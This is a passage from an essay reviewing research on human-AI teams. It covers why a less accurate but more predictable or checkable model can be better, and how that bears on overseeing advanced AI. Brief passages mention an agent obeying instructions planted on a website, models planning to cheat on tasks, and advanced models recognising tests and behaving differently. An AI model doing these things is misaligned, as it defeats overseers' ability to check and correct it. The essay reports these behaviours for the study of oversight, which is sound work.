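# Accuracy and checkability: from human-AI teams to the oversight of advanced AI

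## Why the most accurate model may not be the safest one to rely on

Doctors, loan officers and courts now take advice from AI systems, and some companies let these systems act on their own under supervision. Developers usually compare systems by accuracy, the share of cases a system gets right. But people relying on a system also need to know *which* cases it gets right, and an accuracy figure doesn't include that. Sometimes developers can make those cases easier to identify only by accepting a less accurate system. Researchers who study human-AI teams have asked when that trade is worth making, and more recently so have people who work on overseeing very capable AI.

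Suppose a doctor must decide which patients leaving hospital should enter a costly outpatient programme for those likely to be readmitted within a month, and software advises on each patient. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine such software being wrong about every young patient with low blood pressure and right about everyone else. If 100 out of 1,000 patients are young with low blood pressure, the software is right 900 times. A rival program might be right 950 times, but make its 50 errors on patients with nothing visible in common.

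The rival is clearly more accurate. But a doctor who has learned the first adviser's weakness ignores its advice on the hundred young patients with low blood pressure, works those cases up by hand, and accepts the other 900 recommendations. If the doctor's own judgement is sound, no errors get through. With the rival, the doctor can either accept everything and let fifty errors through, or work up all thousand patients, which saves no labour. A hundred work-ups therefore prevent fifty errors, so the less accurate adviser is better whenever avoiding a wrong decision is worth more than two work-ups. A doctor who got only eighty of the hundred hard cases right would let twenty errors through, which is still fewer than fifty, though each avoided error would then take more work.

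All of this depends on the doctor knowing the adviser's pattern of errors. If a newcomer accepts every recommendation, the less accurate adviser causes twice as much harm as the more accurate one.

### Errors made and errors caught

The doctor in this story is the *overseer*, the person or weaker AI that decides whether to rely on an AI's output. It is now common for one AI model to review another's actions, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body.

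*Checkability* is how easily and reliably an overseer can tell whether an AI's answer or action is right. It depends on both the system and the overseer. A number theorist might verify a proof in an hour that a doctor without that training couldn't check at all. If verifying the proof took a year, it would no longer be usefully checkable even for the number theorist.

The *catch rate* is the share of an AI's errors that the overseer detects. If a model errs in a fraction *e* of cases and the overseer catches a fraction *c* of those errors, undetected errors make up *e* × (1 − *c*) of all cases. A model with 90 percent accuracy and a catch rate of 60 percent leaves four undetected errors per hundred cases. If accuracy rises to 95 percent but the catch rate drops to 10 percent, there are 4.5 per hundred. Halving the number of errors doesn't reduce undetected errors if the share that the overseer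 misses more than doubles.

A high catch rate alone proves little, because an overseer who rejects everything catches every error but gets no use from the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore pairs *overreliance*, accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, with *under-reliance*, rejecting it when it is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that overreliance is a behavior, not a feeling of trust. A tired clerk who distrusts the software may still overrely on it by clicking "accept" when its output is wrong.

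Researchers do not all define overreliance the same way. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) asks people for a decision before showing them the AI's advice, and counts overreliance only when someone abandons a right answer for the AI's wrong one. This excludes anyone who had no idea and took bad advice. A broader definition that includes them is more useful for oversight, because the bad decision goes through either way.

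It may be unfair to blame people for overreliance, which is usually defined as accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a person who is right 60 percent of the time working with an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time. If the person is unsure, accepting the AI's answer is sensible, even though it will occasionally be wrong. The paper prefers to judge the strategy rather than the outcome, so that people are right to accept the AI's answer only when the AI can be expected to do better than they would. That seems right as a standard for judging people, but an uncomfortable consequence is that a sensible overseer of a very accurate system may accept everything and catch no errors.

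### Predicting where a model will fail

People use words like "checkable" and "transparent" for at least three different abilities, and the doctor in the hospital example has only one of them. The doctor can predict where the software will go wrong, but cannot verify a particular recommendation at a glance and does not know how the software arrives at it.

Bansal and colleagues call what the doctor has learned an *error boundary*, the line between the inputs a model gets right and those it gets wrong. Photographers learn one for their cameras' automatic exposure. Fok and Weld note that it is usually accurate but can err on snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers often override it when they see snow.

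This kind of knowledge can make even a very poor model useful. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, consider a model that is no more accurate than a coin flip on a yes-or-no question. The model is useless if its errors are random. But if an explanation shows that it does well on certain groups of loan applicants and badly on others, a loan officer can use it for the groups it handles well, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

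The doctor has to be able to learn the pattern, though, and a gain in accuracy can make that harder. Bansal and colleagues vary their hospital example so that the software gets one in ten of the young patients with low blood pressure right. With the numbers above, its score rises from 900 to 910. This would not hurt a doctor who already knew the rule for certain, but one still trying to work it out now sees ten lucky successes that count as evidence against it. The pattern is also harder to learn when the software uses information that the doctor cannot see, because the advice can be right for one patient and wrong for another who looks identical to the doctor.

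Many models give a rough indication of when they are likely to be wrong. The hospital software is a *classifier*, a program that sorts each case into one of a fixed set of classes, here "likely to return" and "unlikely to return". Most modern classifiers assign a probability to each class and recommend the most probable one. That class's probability is the classifier's *confidence*. An overseer can then accept the high-confidence recommendations and review the low-confidence ones.

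A classifier's confidence helps people decide when to rely on it only if that confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the classifier is right. When a calibrated classifier is 80 percent confident, it is right about 80 percent of the time. Calibration differs from accuracy and is not enough by itself. If 30 percent of patients come back, a classifier that gives every patient a 70 percent chance of staying away is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose among them. A calibrated model is more useful if it is also often confident. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) shows formally that a team can gain from a classifier with this combination even if it is somewhat less accurate overall.

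### Checking a single answer

Sometimes an overseer needs no forecast, because the answer comes with the means to test it. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI reports that a maze has a path from its entrance to its exit. Given only the word "yes", a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it and know within seconds whether the answer is right, without knowing how often the AI has been wrong before or how it found the path.

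Fok and Weld give a hypothetical example in which an AI that is usually wrong still improves a person's accuracy, because the person can recognize its correct answers. The task is to label images with one of a thousand classes. The AI is right only 10 percent of the time, but a person can always tell when it is. Someone who is 80 percent accurate alone accepts the AI's correct answers and labels the rest unaided, which raises their accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 percent.

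Few tasks let a person verify the AI's answer from its explanation. Even in a maze, a drawn path can confirm that a route exists, but a path that runs through a wall does not show that there is no other route. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them settles very little, because the person would need the shortest paths to all three. Some answers cannot be confirmed when the decision is made, whatever the AI shows. Whether a defendant will reoffend, for example, depends partly on events that have not happened yet. The overseer also needs to know enough about the task to recognise a solution, which takes almost no knowledge for a maze but years of training for a tumour on a scan.

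### Following the reasoning

Someone can see how an AI reached its answer and still be unable to tell whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld give the example of a classifier that labels a film review as positive and highlights the sentences that most influenced it, which praise the special effects and the engaging theme. These sentences show the reader why the classifier chose "positive", and they do support that label, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The explanation is a fair account of how the classifier reached its answer but a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Conversely, a mathematician may guess a theorem on a hunch and construct a proof afterwards. The proof doesn't record how the theorem was discovered, but it lets others check the result.

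Reasoning matters more when the AI is a *language model*, a large neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text so far. Developers train many language models further by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make whatever led to high scores more likely. Often the score depends only on the outcome, such as whether a sum is correct or whether code passes its tests.

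Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained in this way to work through a problem at length before responding. The text such a model writes for itself before it answers or acts is its *chain of thought*. A model doing long division might write out each partial remainder, then use it to get the next one. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading systems, any sufficiently long series of steps must pass through this text, which the model uses as a scratchpad. If training rewards only the final result, it doesn't directly reward the model for making its chain of thought look acceptable. The chain of thought may therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as a plan to cheat on the task.

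A reader can use the chain of thought even where there is no answer to check. If an AI agent transfers money out of an account, the transfer may look like any other, and only the chain of thought may reveal that the agent was obeying an instruction planted on a website. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls the wider property monitorability and defines it as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence.

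A readable chain of thought can still be incomplete, because some of the computation inside the network never appears as text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores *legibility*, how easily a person can follow the text, separately from *coverage*, whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed. A chain of thought in a language the user cannot read gets zero for legibility but can get full marks for coverage. A chain of thought in which the model picks a multiple-choice answer at random can also get full marks for coverage, provided the text admits the guess. Legibility does not measure whether the reasoning is good, so a bad argument can still get a high legibility score.

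### A narrow tool and a stronger system

A person advised by a narrow tool makes the final decision and could do the task alone, though it would take longer. They need to know whether they would make better decisions with a less accurate tool whose errors they can foresee or detect. People overseeing a system more capable than they are have to decide how much capability, if any, to give up so that they can still tell whether the system is doing what they intend.

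A "yes" to the narrow question does not settle the wider one. The doctor can work up a patient by hand and usually get it right, but nobody can work out by hand a design that no human could have produced. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that people want AI partly because it can produce such things. The doctor also learned the software's weakness by seeing which patients came back. An overseer who cannot tell good work from bad gets no such feedback, or gets it only after the harm has happened.

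The readmission software behaves the same way in testing as in use, but more advanced systems may not. According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), the most advanced models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, so the pattern of failure overseers observe in testing may differ from the one they face in use. Even for simple classifiers, Bansal and colleagues warned in 2020 that accepting confident recommendations without further thought can be dangerous in practice, because a change in conditions can produce failures nobody has seen before.

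Some of the narrow result probably carries over. A person who could never have found the way through a huge maze can still check a path by tracing it, whether the solver that drew it is superhuman or mediocre. How much of an advanced system's work can be checked this way is an empirical question. For open-ended jobs, such as running a research project over several weeks, the share may well be small.

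## How a less accurate model can produce better team decisions

The doctor in the readmission example did better with the less accurate adviser because its errors followed a pattern the doctor knew. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal and colleagues formalized this idea for a person who relies on the classifier's stated confidence instead of a learned pattern, then trained classifiers to suit such a person. The theoretical argument holds up well, but the experiments support it much less than you would think from the headline numbers.

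### Accept or solve

For each case, the classifier recommends a decision and states its confidence. The person then either accepts the recommendation as final or solves the case unaided, ignoring the recommendation. A correct final decision scores 1, and a wrong one scores −β, where β is at least 1. Solving also subtracts λ for the person's time and effort, while accepting subtracts nothing.

| | Decision correct | Decision wrong |
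|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

*Team utility* is the average of these payoffs over many cases, so it reflects both the quality of the decisions and the person's labour. The *accept region* is the set of cases in which the person accepts.

The model makes strong assumptions about the person. Someone who solves a case gets it right with probability *a*, the same for every case. The person always picks the option with the higher expected payoff, and treats the classifier's confidence *p* as the chance that the recommendation is right.

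Accepting then has an expected payoff of *p* − (1 − *p*)β, and solving has one of *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ. The person accepts when the first is at least as large as the second:

*p* − (1 − *p*)β ≥ *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ

Adding β to both sides leaves (1 + β)*p* ≥ (1 + β)*a* − λ. Dividing by 1 + β gives the lowest confidence at which the person accepts:

*c* = *a* − λ/(1 + β)

The person wants the classifier to be about as reliable as they are, but will accept somewhat lower reliability because it saves them work. The gap they will accept shrinks as mistakes become more serious.

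Below the threshold, the classifier's accuracy doesn't affect the team's decisions, because the person ignores the recommendation. A developer can let the classifier get worse on those cases without harming the team, and the team benefits if that makes the classifier more accurate, or more often confident, on the rest.

### A worked example

For a person who never errs (*a* = 1), with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Model 1 has 60 cases at 90 percent confidence and 40 at 74 percent, just too low for the person to accept. Model 2 has 80 cases at 90 percent and 20 at 50 percent, which is no better than chance. Both models are calibrated.

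| Per 100 cases | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct if used alone | 83.6 | 82 |
| Accepted and correct | 54 | 72 |
| Accepted and wrong | 6 | 8 |
| Solved by the person | 40 | 20 |
| Total utility | 54 − 6 + 40 × 0.5 = 68 | 72 − 8 + 20 × 0.5 = 74 |

Model 2 is less accurate than Model 1, but the team averages 0.74 per case with it, against 0.68 with Model 1. The team also makes more mistakes with Model 2, eight against six. It still scores higher because the person solves twenty fewer cases, which saves 10 units of effort, while the two extra mistakes lose 2 units each (the missed reward and the penalty). The team's decisions are therefore better once effort is counted, but someone who cared only about avoiding errors would prefer Model 1.

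The less accurate model's advantage disappears if the threshold moves far enough in either direction. As β rises to 4, the threshold rises to 0.9 and the advantage shrinks to zero. Beyond that, the person solves everything and neither model helps. If solving instead cost a full unit, or if the person were right only 75 percent of the time, the threshold would fall to 0.5. The person would then accept everything, and the more accurate model would be better, at 0.672 to 0.64.

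There is also no tradeoff if one model can perform very well on every input. Bansal and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff with a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a single straight line. Tilting the line moves one cluster of points out of the uncertain zone but puts another cluster on the wrong side. A more flexible classifier could bend the boundary around both clusters.

### What the experiments found

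Ordinary training minimises *log-loss*, a penalty that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct answer. Bansal and colleagues trained some classifiers this way and others to maximise team utility, using the same values of *a*, λ and β as in the example above. They tried linear classifiers and small neural networks on six datasets, and averaged the results over 50 random splits into training and test data. The two synthetic datasets were Scenario1, which they built to resemble their illustration, and Moons, a standard classification problem with two crescents of points. The other four covered German credit applications, FICO credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital.

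Training for team utility from a random start failed. The untrained classifiers had low confidence on nearly everything, so the simulated person solved every case and small changes to the classifier had no effect on team utility. The researchers therefore started from classifiers already trained with log-loss.

They kept two scores. *Expected utility* uses the probability the classifier gave to the true answer: an accepted case in which it gave the true answer 90 percent scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. *Empirical utility* counts the actual payoffs: 1 for accepting a correct recommendation, −1 for accepting a wrong one, and 0.5 for each case this perfect person solves. For the linear classifiers, switching from log-loss to team utility had these effects:

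| Dataset | Accuracy with log-loss | Change in accuracy | Change in expected utility | Change in empirical utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1 | 0.858 | −0.165 | +0.102 | +0.061 |
| Moons | 0.885 | −0.020 | +0.079 | −0.006 |
| Hospital deaths | 0.881 | −0.004 | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| Reoffending | 0.669 | −0.170 | +0.015 | −0.020 |
| FICO credit risk | 0.729 | −0.247 | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| German credit | 0.754 | −0.015 | 0 | −0.019 |

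(The paper's text disagrees with its own table about Scenario1. It describes a rise in expected utility from 0.524 to 0.606, which is a gain of 0.082 rather than 0.102.)

Expected utility mostly rose while accuracy fell, as the theory predicts, but empirical utility, the utility of the team's actual decisions, usually fell too. The results for neural networks were much the same, with empirical utility improving only on the two synthetic datasets. On all four real datasets, empirical utility was lower after the new training with both kinds of classifier.

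Bansal and colleagues acknowledged the mismatch and checked whether the training procedure had got stuck. They cut the datasets down to two features and searched exhaustively through linear classifiers, and the mismatch remained. When they searched directly for the highest empirical utility, they found better classifiers for some datasets. The gains on test data were 0.068 on Scenario1 and 0.034 on Moons, but only 0.007 on reoffending and 0.005 on hospital deaths. Both credit datasets showed small losses, which they attributed to overfitting. So the effect probably exists outside synthetic data, but it was tiny in the real datasets tested here.

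The strangest result is on FICO, where the retrained classifier learned to be uncertain about every case, which left all the work to the person. Bansal and colleagues suggest that AI advice may not make sense for this task, since the original classifier's expected utility was 0.487 and a perfect person working alone gets 0.5. But the original classifier's *empirical* utility, based on actual decisions, was 0.575. By that measure its advice was useful, and retraining removed that benefit.

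The study used a formula in place of human subjects, and the paper calls for tests with real people.

### A problem with the score

Bansal and colleagues write that expected utility encourages calibrated confidence. Their formula implies the opposite, which the paper does not discuss.

If a classifier is right on 90 percent of accepted cases and β = 1, its average score still depends on its stated confidence. With a stated confidence of 0.9, which matches its accuracy, each correct recommendation scores 0.8 and each wrong one scores −0.8, for an average of 0.64. With a stated confidence of 1, the scores are 1 and −1, and the average is 0.8. The actual utility is 0.8 both times, because the person accepts the same cases and makes the same mistakes.

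More generally, for a two-way choice with β = 1, a classifier that is right with probability *p* and has confidence *q* gets an average score of (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) on accepted cases. If *p* is above one half, this score rises linearly with *q* until *q* = 1. Log-loss doesn't have this fault, because its average is lowest when *q* equals *p*. In the worked example, the two models would score 0.584 and 0.612 if their confidence matched their accuracy. Model 1 could overtake Model 2 with a score of 0.68 if its confidence were raised to 1 on the sixty cases it already handles well.

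This score is low for moderate confidence, even when that confidence is accurate. Advice that is right 80 percent of the time is worth 0.6 when the person accepts it, compared with 0.5 when the person solves the case, but a classifier that accurately reports 80 percent confidence scores only 0.36. Training can raise the score by making the classifier overstate its confidence or by leaving the case to the person. The latter may be what happened with FICO.

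The neural network's results on Moons suggest that exaggeration happened too. After ordinary training, the network already got every test case right. Training for team utility raised its expected utility from 0.944 to 0.993 but its empirical utility by only 0.006, so nearly all of the apparent gain must have come from higher stated confidence.

This makes it hard to interpret the tests that varied human skill and the cost of mistakes, which report only expected utility. When *a* fell from 1 to 0.8, the gain for linear classifiers rose from 0.013 to 0.133 on FICO and from 0.102 to 0.324 on Scenario1. Bansal and colleagues explain that a weaker decision-maker has more use for advice and accepts more of it. That is true, but a larger accept region also contains more cases where exaggeration raises the score. When β rose from 1 to 5, gains on Scenario1 and the hospital data fell to zero, as expected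 if the person accepts less and less advice, but the gain on German credit rose from zero to 0.118.

This makes the paper's gains in expected utility weak evidence that real teams would benefit, but it doesn't affect the threshold or the worked example, which are based on actual payoffs.

### Letting the machine choose who decides

In the accept-or-solve model, the person chooses when to rely on the classifier, whereas in *learning to defer* the system chooses. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a model that either makes a prediction or outputs PASS, which leaves the decision to a human. Earlier methods penalized the model by a fixed amount for every PASS. In this method, the penalty depends on how badly the human would do on that particular case, so it doesn't assume that the person is equally accurate everywhere, and it allows for a person who has information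 the model lacks. In the paper's example, a model that is poor at detecting one type of melanoma should normally pass such cases on, but not to a doctor who is even worse at them.

The researchers tested the method with simulated decision-makers. In one test on reoffending data, they flipped the decision-maker's prediction 30 percent of the time for younger defendants, which made the decision-maker less accurate overall than the model. The best deferring systems still beat both the model and the decision-maker, and they passed the decision-maker more cases from the older group, where it was reliable.

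Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the ideal rule, which is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right on the case. This is almost the accept-or-solve threshold with λ set to zero and *a* varying from case to case. They also show why it can be a mistake to build the most accurate classifier first and add the deferral rule afterwards. If there are two groups of cases and the expert handles the larger one perfectly, a linear classifier trained on everything may compromise between the groups and do badly on both. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can ignore the expert's group and fit the other one well. Its accuracy over all cases may be very low, but this does no harm because the expert decides the cases it would get wrong.

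Their training method adds "defer" as one more class the network can output. On a set of small photographs, with an expert simulated from real people's labels, the combined system was 96.3 percent accurate, compared with 95.1 percent for a method that trained the classifier separately. But it sent 48 percent of the pictures to the expert, compared with 21 percent for the older method. That is about 27 more human judgements per hundred pictures to prevent about 1.2 errors. Whether this is an improvement depends on the price of labour, which the comparison leaves out.

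In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) penalize their system each time it consults a person, and they train the classifier together with the rule for when to consult. They used recorded answers from volunteers who classified galaxies and from pathologists who looked for breast cancer in lymph nodes under time pressure. In the pathology data, more than 68 percent of the human errors fell in a group containing 10 percent of the slides. A conventionally trained classifier got 29 percent of that group wrong, while the jointly trained one got none wrong. In exchange, the jointly trained classifier made more errors on slides that the pathologists almost never misread.

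This is the clearest example of a model giving up accuracy where people are strong to gain it where they are weak, but it is based on 127 slides, and the total loss (errors plus fees) fell by only 2 percent. Gains were larger on the galaxy data. For one family of models, joint training cut the loss by an average of 39 percent with the simplest networks and about 9 percent with two-layer ones. Wilder and colleagues conclude that the method helps most when the model is too limited to learn the whole task.

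They also found larger gains when a missed cancer was penalized twice as heavily as a false alarm. This is consistent with the finding that gains usually shrink as β rises. Raising β increases the penalty for every error, which leads the person to do the work themselves. Penalizing only missed cancers more heavily instead makes it more useful for a limited model to focus on avoiding them.

In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove that deferral requires the part of the system that assigns cases to have detailed enough information about where the human is better and where the model is. This requirement gets harder to meet as the human becomes more expert. If the human relies on information the system can't access, such as what they have learned from years of knowing a patient, the system can't fully meet it.

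Even when a fixed rule combines two opinions, the result can be less accurate than either one alone. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers strategies that turn calibrated predictions from two or more agents into one decision. Any such strategy will sometimes do worse than the least accurate agent, unless it always follows the same agent except when another is certain. The accept-or-solve model avoids this result by assuming that the person is just as accurate on the cases that are hard for the classifier. In practice, those cases may be hard for people too.

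### When people do not follow the formula

The less accurate model in the worked example saved labour but led to more errors. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-assisted Decision Making*, show that a less accurate AI can also make the final decisions more accurate. They ignore effort and measure how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the confidence is uninformative.

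Suppose a person is right 70 percent of the time. The formula predicts that an AI with 80 percent accuracy and a separation of 0.6 raises this person's accuracy to about 80 percent, while an AI with 70 percent accuracy and a separation of 0.9 raises it to about 83 percent. The less accurate AI helps more because the person can tell when to ignore it. This reversal can't happen if the person is only guessing.

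The formula still assumes someone who weighs both confidences perfectly. Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, who judged which colour of dot was most common in a three-second animation. The advice they received varied in both accuracy and separation. Li and Steyvers report that more informative confidence improved people's decisions, and that less accurate advice sometimes led to better decisions.

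Real people often don't take stated confidence at face value. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) had participants answer questions about paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes, see advice, and then revise their answers if they wished. The advice was the averaged answers of earlier participants, standing in for an AI. People changed their response only about half the time, although the advice was usually better than their own judgement. The researchers fitted a model of this behaviour and used it to find the most effective way to distort the stated confidence, which was to exaggerate it without changing which option the advice favoured.

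In a follow-up with British participants, exaggerated advice raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities, compared with honest advice. The combined difference for British and American participants was statistically significant. Exaggeration changed what people did here, whereas in the expected-utility score it can change only the score itself. It worked because people were underusing good advice. But it also makes wrong advice more persuasive, and could easily do harm with a worse adviser or a more expert user. The researchers agree that it can mislead people, and say the method isn't ready for practical use.

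Trust may also depend on how often the AI contradicts people when they feel sure. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) assume that a confident person keeps their own answer, while an unsure person is less likely to follow the AI the more often it disagrees with them on cases they feel confident about. Correcting people when they are confident may therefore make them less likely to follow the AI when they need help.

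Amin and colleagues tested this on pictures of everyday objects and dog breeds, simulating team decisions from data on human accuracy and confidence. A standard AI was 69.9 percent accurate, and the team reached 69.1 percent. An AI trained for the team was 4.9 points less accurate, at 65.0 percent, but team accuracy was 1.8 points higher, at 70.9 percent. Amin and colleagues had stopped training once the AI reached about human level, so that the person could still contribute, which left the models weaker than they needed to be. A system that switched between two specialised models largely removed the conflict between accuracy and teamwork. Its team accuracy was higher still, at 75.1 percent, and it was also by far the most accurate when used alone, at 82.6 percent.

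Someone using AI advice can also check it to some degree, rather than accepting it blindly or redoing the work. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much effort to spend on checking. More checking catches more errors, with diminishing returns. Even so, a tiny difference in checking skill can switch the worker's best choice from doing the task by hand to delegating it, or from delegating with checks to delegating without them.

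They also separate the worker's interests from the employer's, which a single team utility cannot do. In their example, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. Suppose the effort of doing the task by hand lowers the worker's utility by 2.5 units. Delegating without any checks then leaves the worker 1.1 units better off and the employer 1.85 units worse off, because failures hurt the employer more and the worker's effort matters less to it. Delegating this way is rational for a worker who is bad enough at checking, so the quality of the work can fall even when no one misjudges the AI.

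All of these models treat the person's abilities as fixed. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025), by contrast, an algorithm chooses which facts a person should consider, and the person gradually learns how much each fact matters. The most informative facts may lead to worse decisions at first, because the person doesn't yet know how to use them. The more weight the algorithm gives to future decisions, and the better the person learns, the more often it should choose those facts despite the early loss of accuracy.

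## What helps people predict and catch a model's mistakes

A less accurate AI makes a better teammate only if the person working with it can tell its good advice from its bad. The formal models mostly assume this ability, but in practice people have to learn where the AI tends to fail or check each answer. Researchers have tested several ways of helping them do this. Some of the most popular had no effect, and one made things worse.

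### Learning a pattern of errors

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues used a game to study how people learn an AI's error boundary. Coloured shapes came down an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin labelled each one defective or not. Players could accept the label, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Or they could press a "compute" button, which always gave the correct label but earned nothing. The true labels were random, so players couldn't get better at spotting defects and could only learn when to trust Marvin.

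Marvin's mistakes followed a rule, such as being wrong on every small circle. One player first learned to reject its advice on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to reject those too. After one more slip on a small red circle, the player realised that colour made no difference and played perfectly from then on. Most players improved in the same gradual way.

Some error patterns were harder to learn than others. Players earned less when Marvin failed on two kinds of object (say, red squares and small circles) instead of one, and when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to rule out. Randomness in Marvin's errors had the largest effect. When Marvin was always right outside the pattern but wrong on only 70 or 85 percent of the objects inside it, players still improved, and by the end nearly all of them made the best choice.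 When Marvin was also wrong on 15 percent of the objects outside the pattern, only about half of the players chose well, and that share hardly changed during the game.

The payoffs may explain part of that last result. Outside the pattern, accepting a label earns the player 4 cents if Marvin is always right, but an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) if Marvin is wrong 15 percent of the time. Players in the second case therefore had much less reason to work out the pattern. The groups also had only 25 people each, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter as likely spam. This may have removed some people who honestly tried to learn the pattern and failed, in which case the results make learning look easier than it is.

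Bansal and colleagues therefore recommend that developers choosing between two equally accurate models pick the one with simpler and more consistent errors. If the model with such errors is slightly less accurate, developers should weigh the lost accuracy against the errors that people would otherwise accept by mistake.

People who know when a model fails can sometimes prevent the failure, as well as reject bad advice. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers had planted faults in the AI. One version stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could lure enemies elsewhere to avoid triggering the fault. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may sometimes be a better partner than a more capable one.

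Both studies used games with artificial faults, and there is still little evidence from other settings. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) noted that few researchers had compared different patterns of AI error.

### When an update moves the errors

What a person has learned about an AI's errors can stop being true when the AI is updated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who has used readmission software for a year. The software is 95 percent accurate, and the doctor has learned to trust its advice on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts the advice on these patients, and so accepts wrong advice in cases where the old version was reliable.

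In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. By analogy, Bansal and colleagues call an AI update compatible with a user's expectations if it introduces no errors where the user trusts the AI and the old model was right. A developer with thousands of users can't know what each of them trusts, so the paper also defines a score that ignores the user:

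compatibility = (cases both models get right) ÷ (cases the old model gets right)

A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors, and 0 means the new model fails wherever the old one succeeded. But the score weights all new errors equally, so it can be high even in the doctor's situation. Out of 1,000 patients, the old version is right for 950 and the new one is wrong for 20. Even if all 20 are elderly patients whom the old version got right, the score is 930/950, or about 0.98. A developer who looked only at this score would probably install the update.

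Ordinary retraining ignores what the old model got right. Bansal and colleagues add a second term to the training loss:

new loss = *L* + *w* × *D*

*L* is the usual log-loss on a case. *D*, the dissonance, equals *L* if the old model got the case right and zero if it didn't, and the developer chooses the weight *w*. This is the same as counting each case the old model got right 1 + *w* times, so those cases count double when *w* = 1. Training then puts more weight on keeping old successes and relatively less on fixing old mistakes. The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, but that also pushes it to copy the old model's mistakes.

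Another experiment with the Marvin game tested how updates affect people. Players judged 150 objects, and halfway through, some got an update that raised Marvin's accuracy from 80 to 85 percent. For some of these players, the update only removed errors. For example, if Marvin had been failing on blue squares, it now failed only on small blue squares. These players did better than those who got no update. For others, the update introduced new errors, and they did worse than those who got no update because they had to learn a new pattern.

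The extra accuracy could raise players' earnings only slightly. A player who knew Marvin's errors perfectly would earn $2.40 on the last 75 objects if Marvin were 80 percent accurate and $2.55 if it were 85 percent accurate. One mistaken acceptance costs 16 cents, more than the whole gain. Players' scores stabilized again after the disruption, so over a longer period they might well have earned more with the more accurate Marvin.

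Bansal and colleagues then measured how often ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The table gives each classifier's *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Prediction | Type of classifier | AUC, old | AUC, new | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
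| Reoffending | Linear | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Credit risk | Linear | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Hospital deaths | Linear | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Hospital deaths | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The AUC rose with every update, but the new classifiers failed on between 24 and 60 percent of the cases that the old ones had got right. The update with the 60 percent figure could have improved accuracy only if the old classifier was right less than 62.5 percent of the time. The table doesn't show that it did, because AUC measures ranking and can rise while accuracy falls.

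With the added penalty, developers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of performance, but further gains came with a substantial loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user to improve this tradeoff, with very uneven results. One variant improved the tradeoff by 71.9 percent for one group of users and worsened it by 20.7 percent for another.

### Models that people can read

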